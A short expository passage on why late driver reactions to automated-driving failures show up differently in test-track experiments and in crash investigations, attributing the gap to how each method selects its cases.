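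Late responses appear in both the track experiment and the crash investigations, but for different reasons. The drivers who crashed on the test track had mostly been watching the road, while the drivers in Tempe and San Antonio were looking at something else. How researchers and investigators collect cases could explain much of this difference. A participant with a test leader in the back seat is unlikely to watch a video, so a track experiment will underestimate distraction. If a driver watches a stopped car get closer and waits for the automation to brake, and it does, no crash occurs and nobody investigates. Crash files therefore miss attentive drivers who may wait just as long when the automation doesn't brake.
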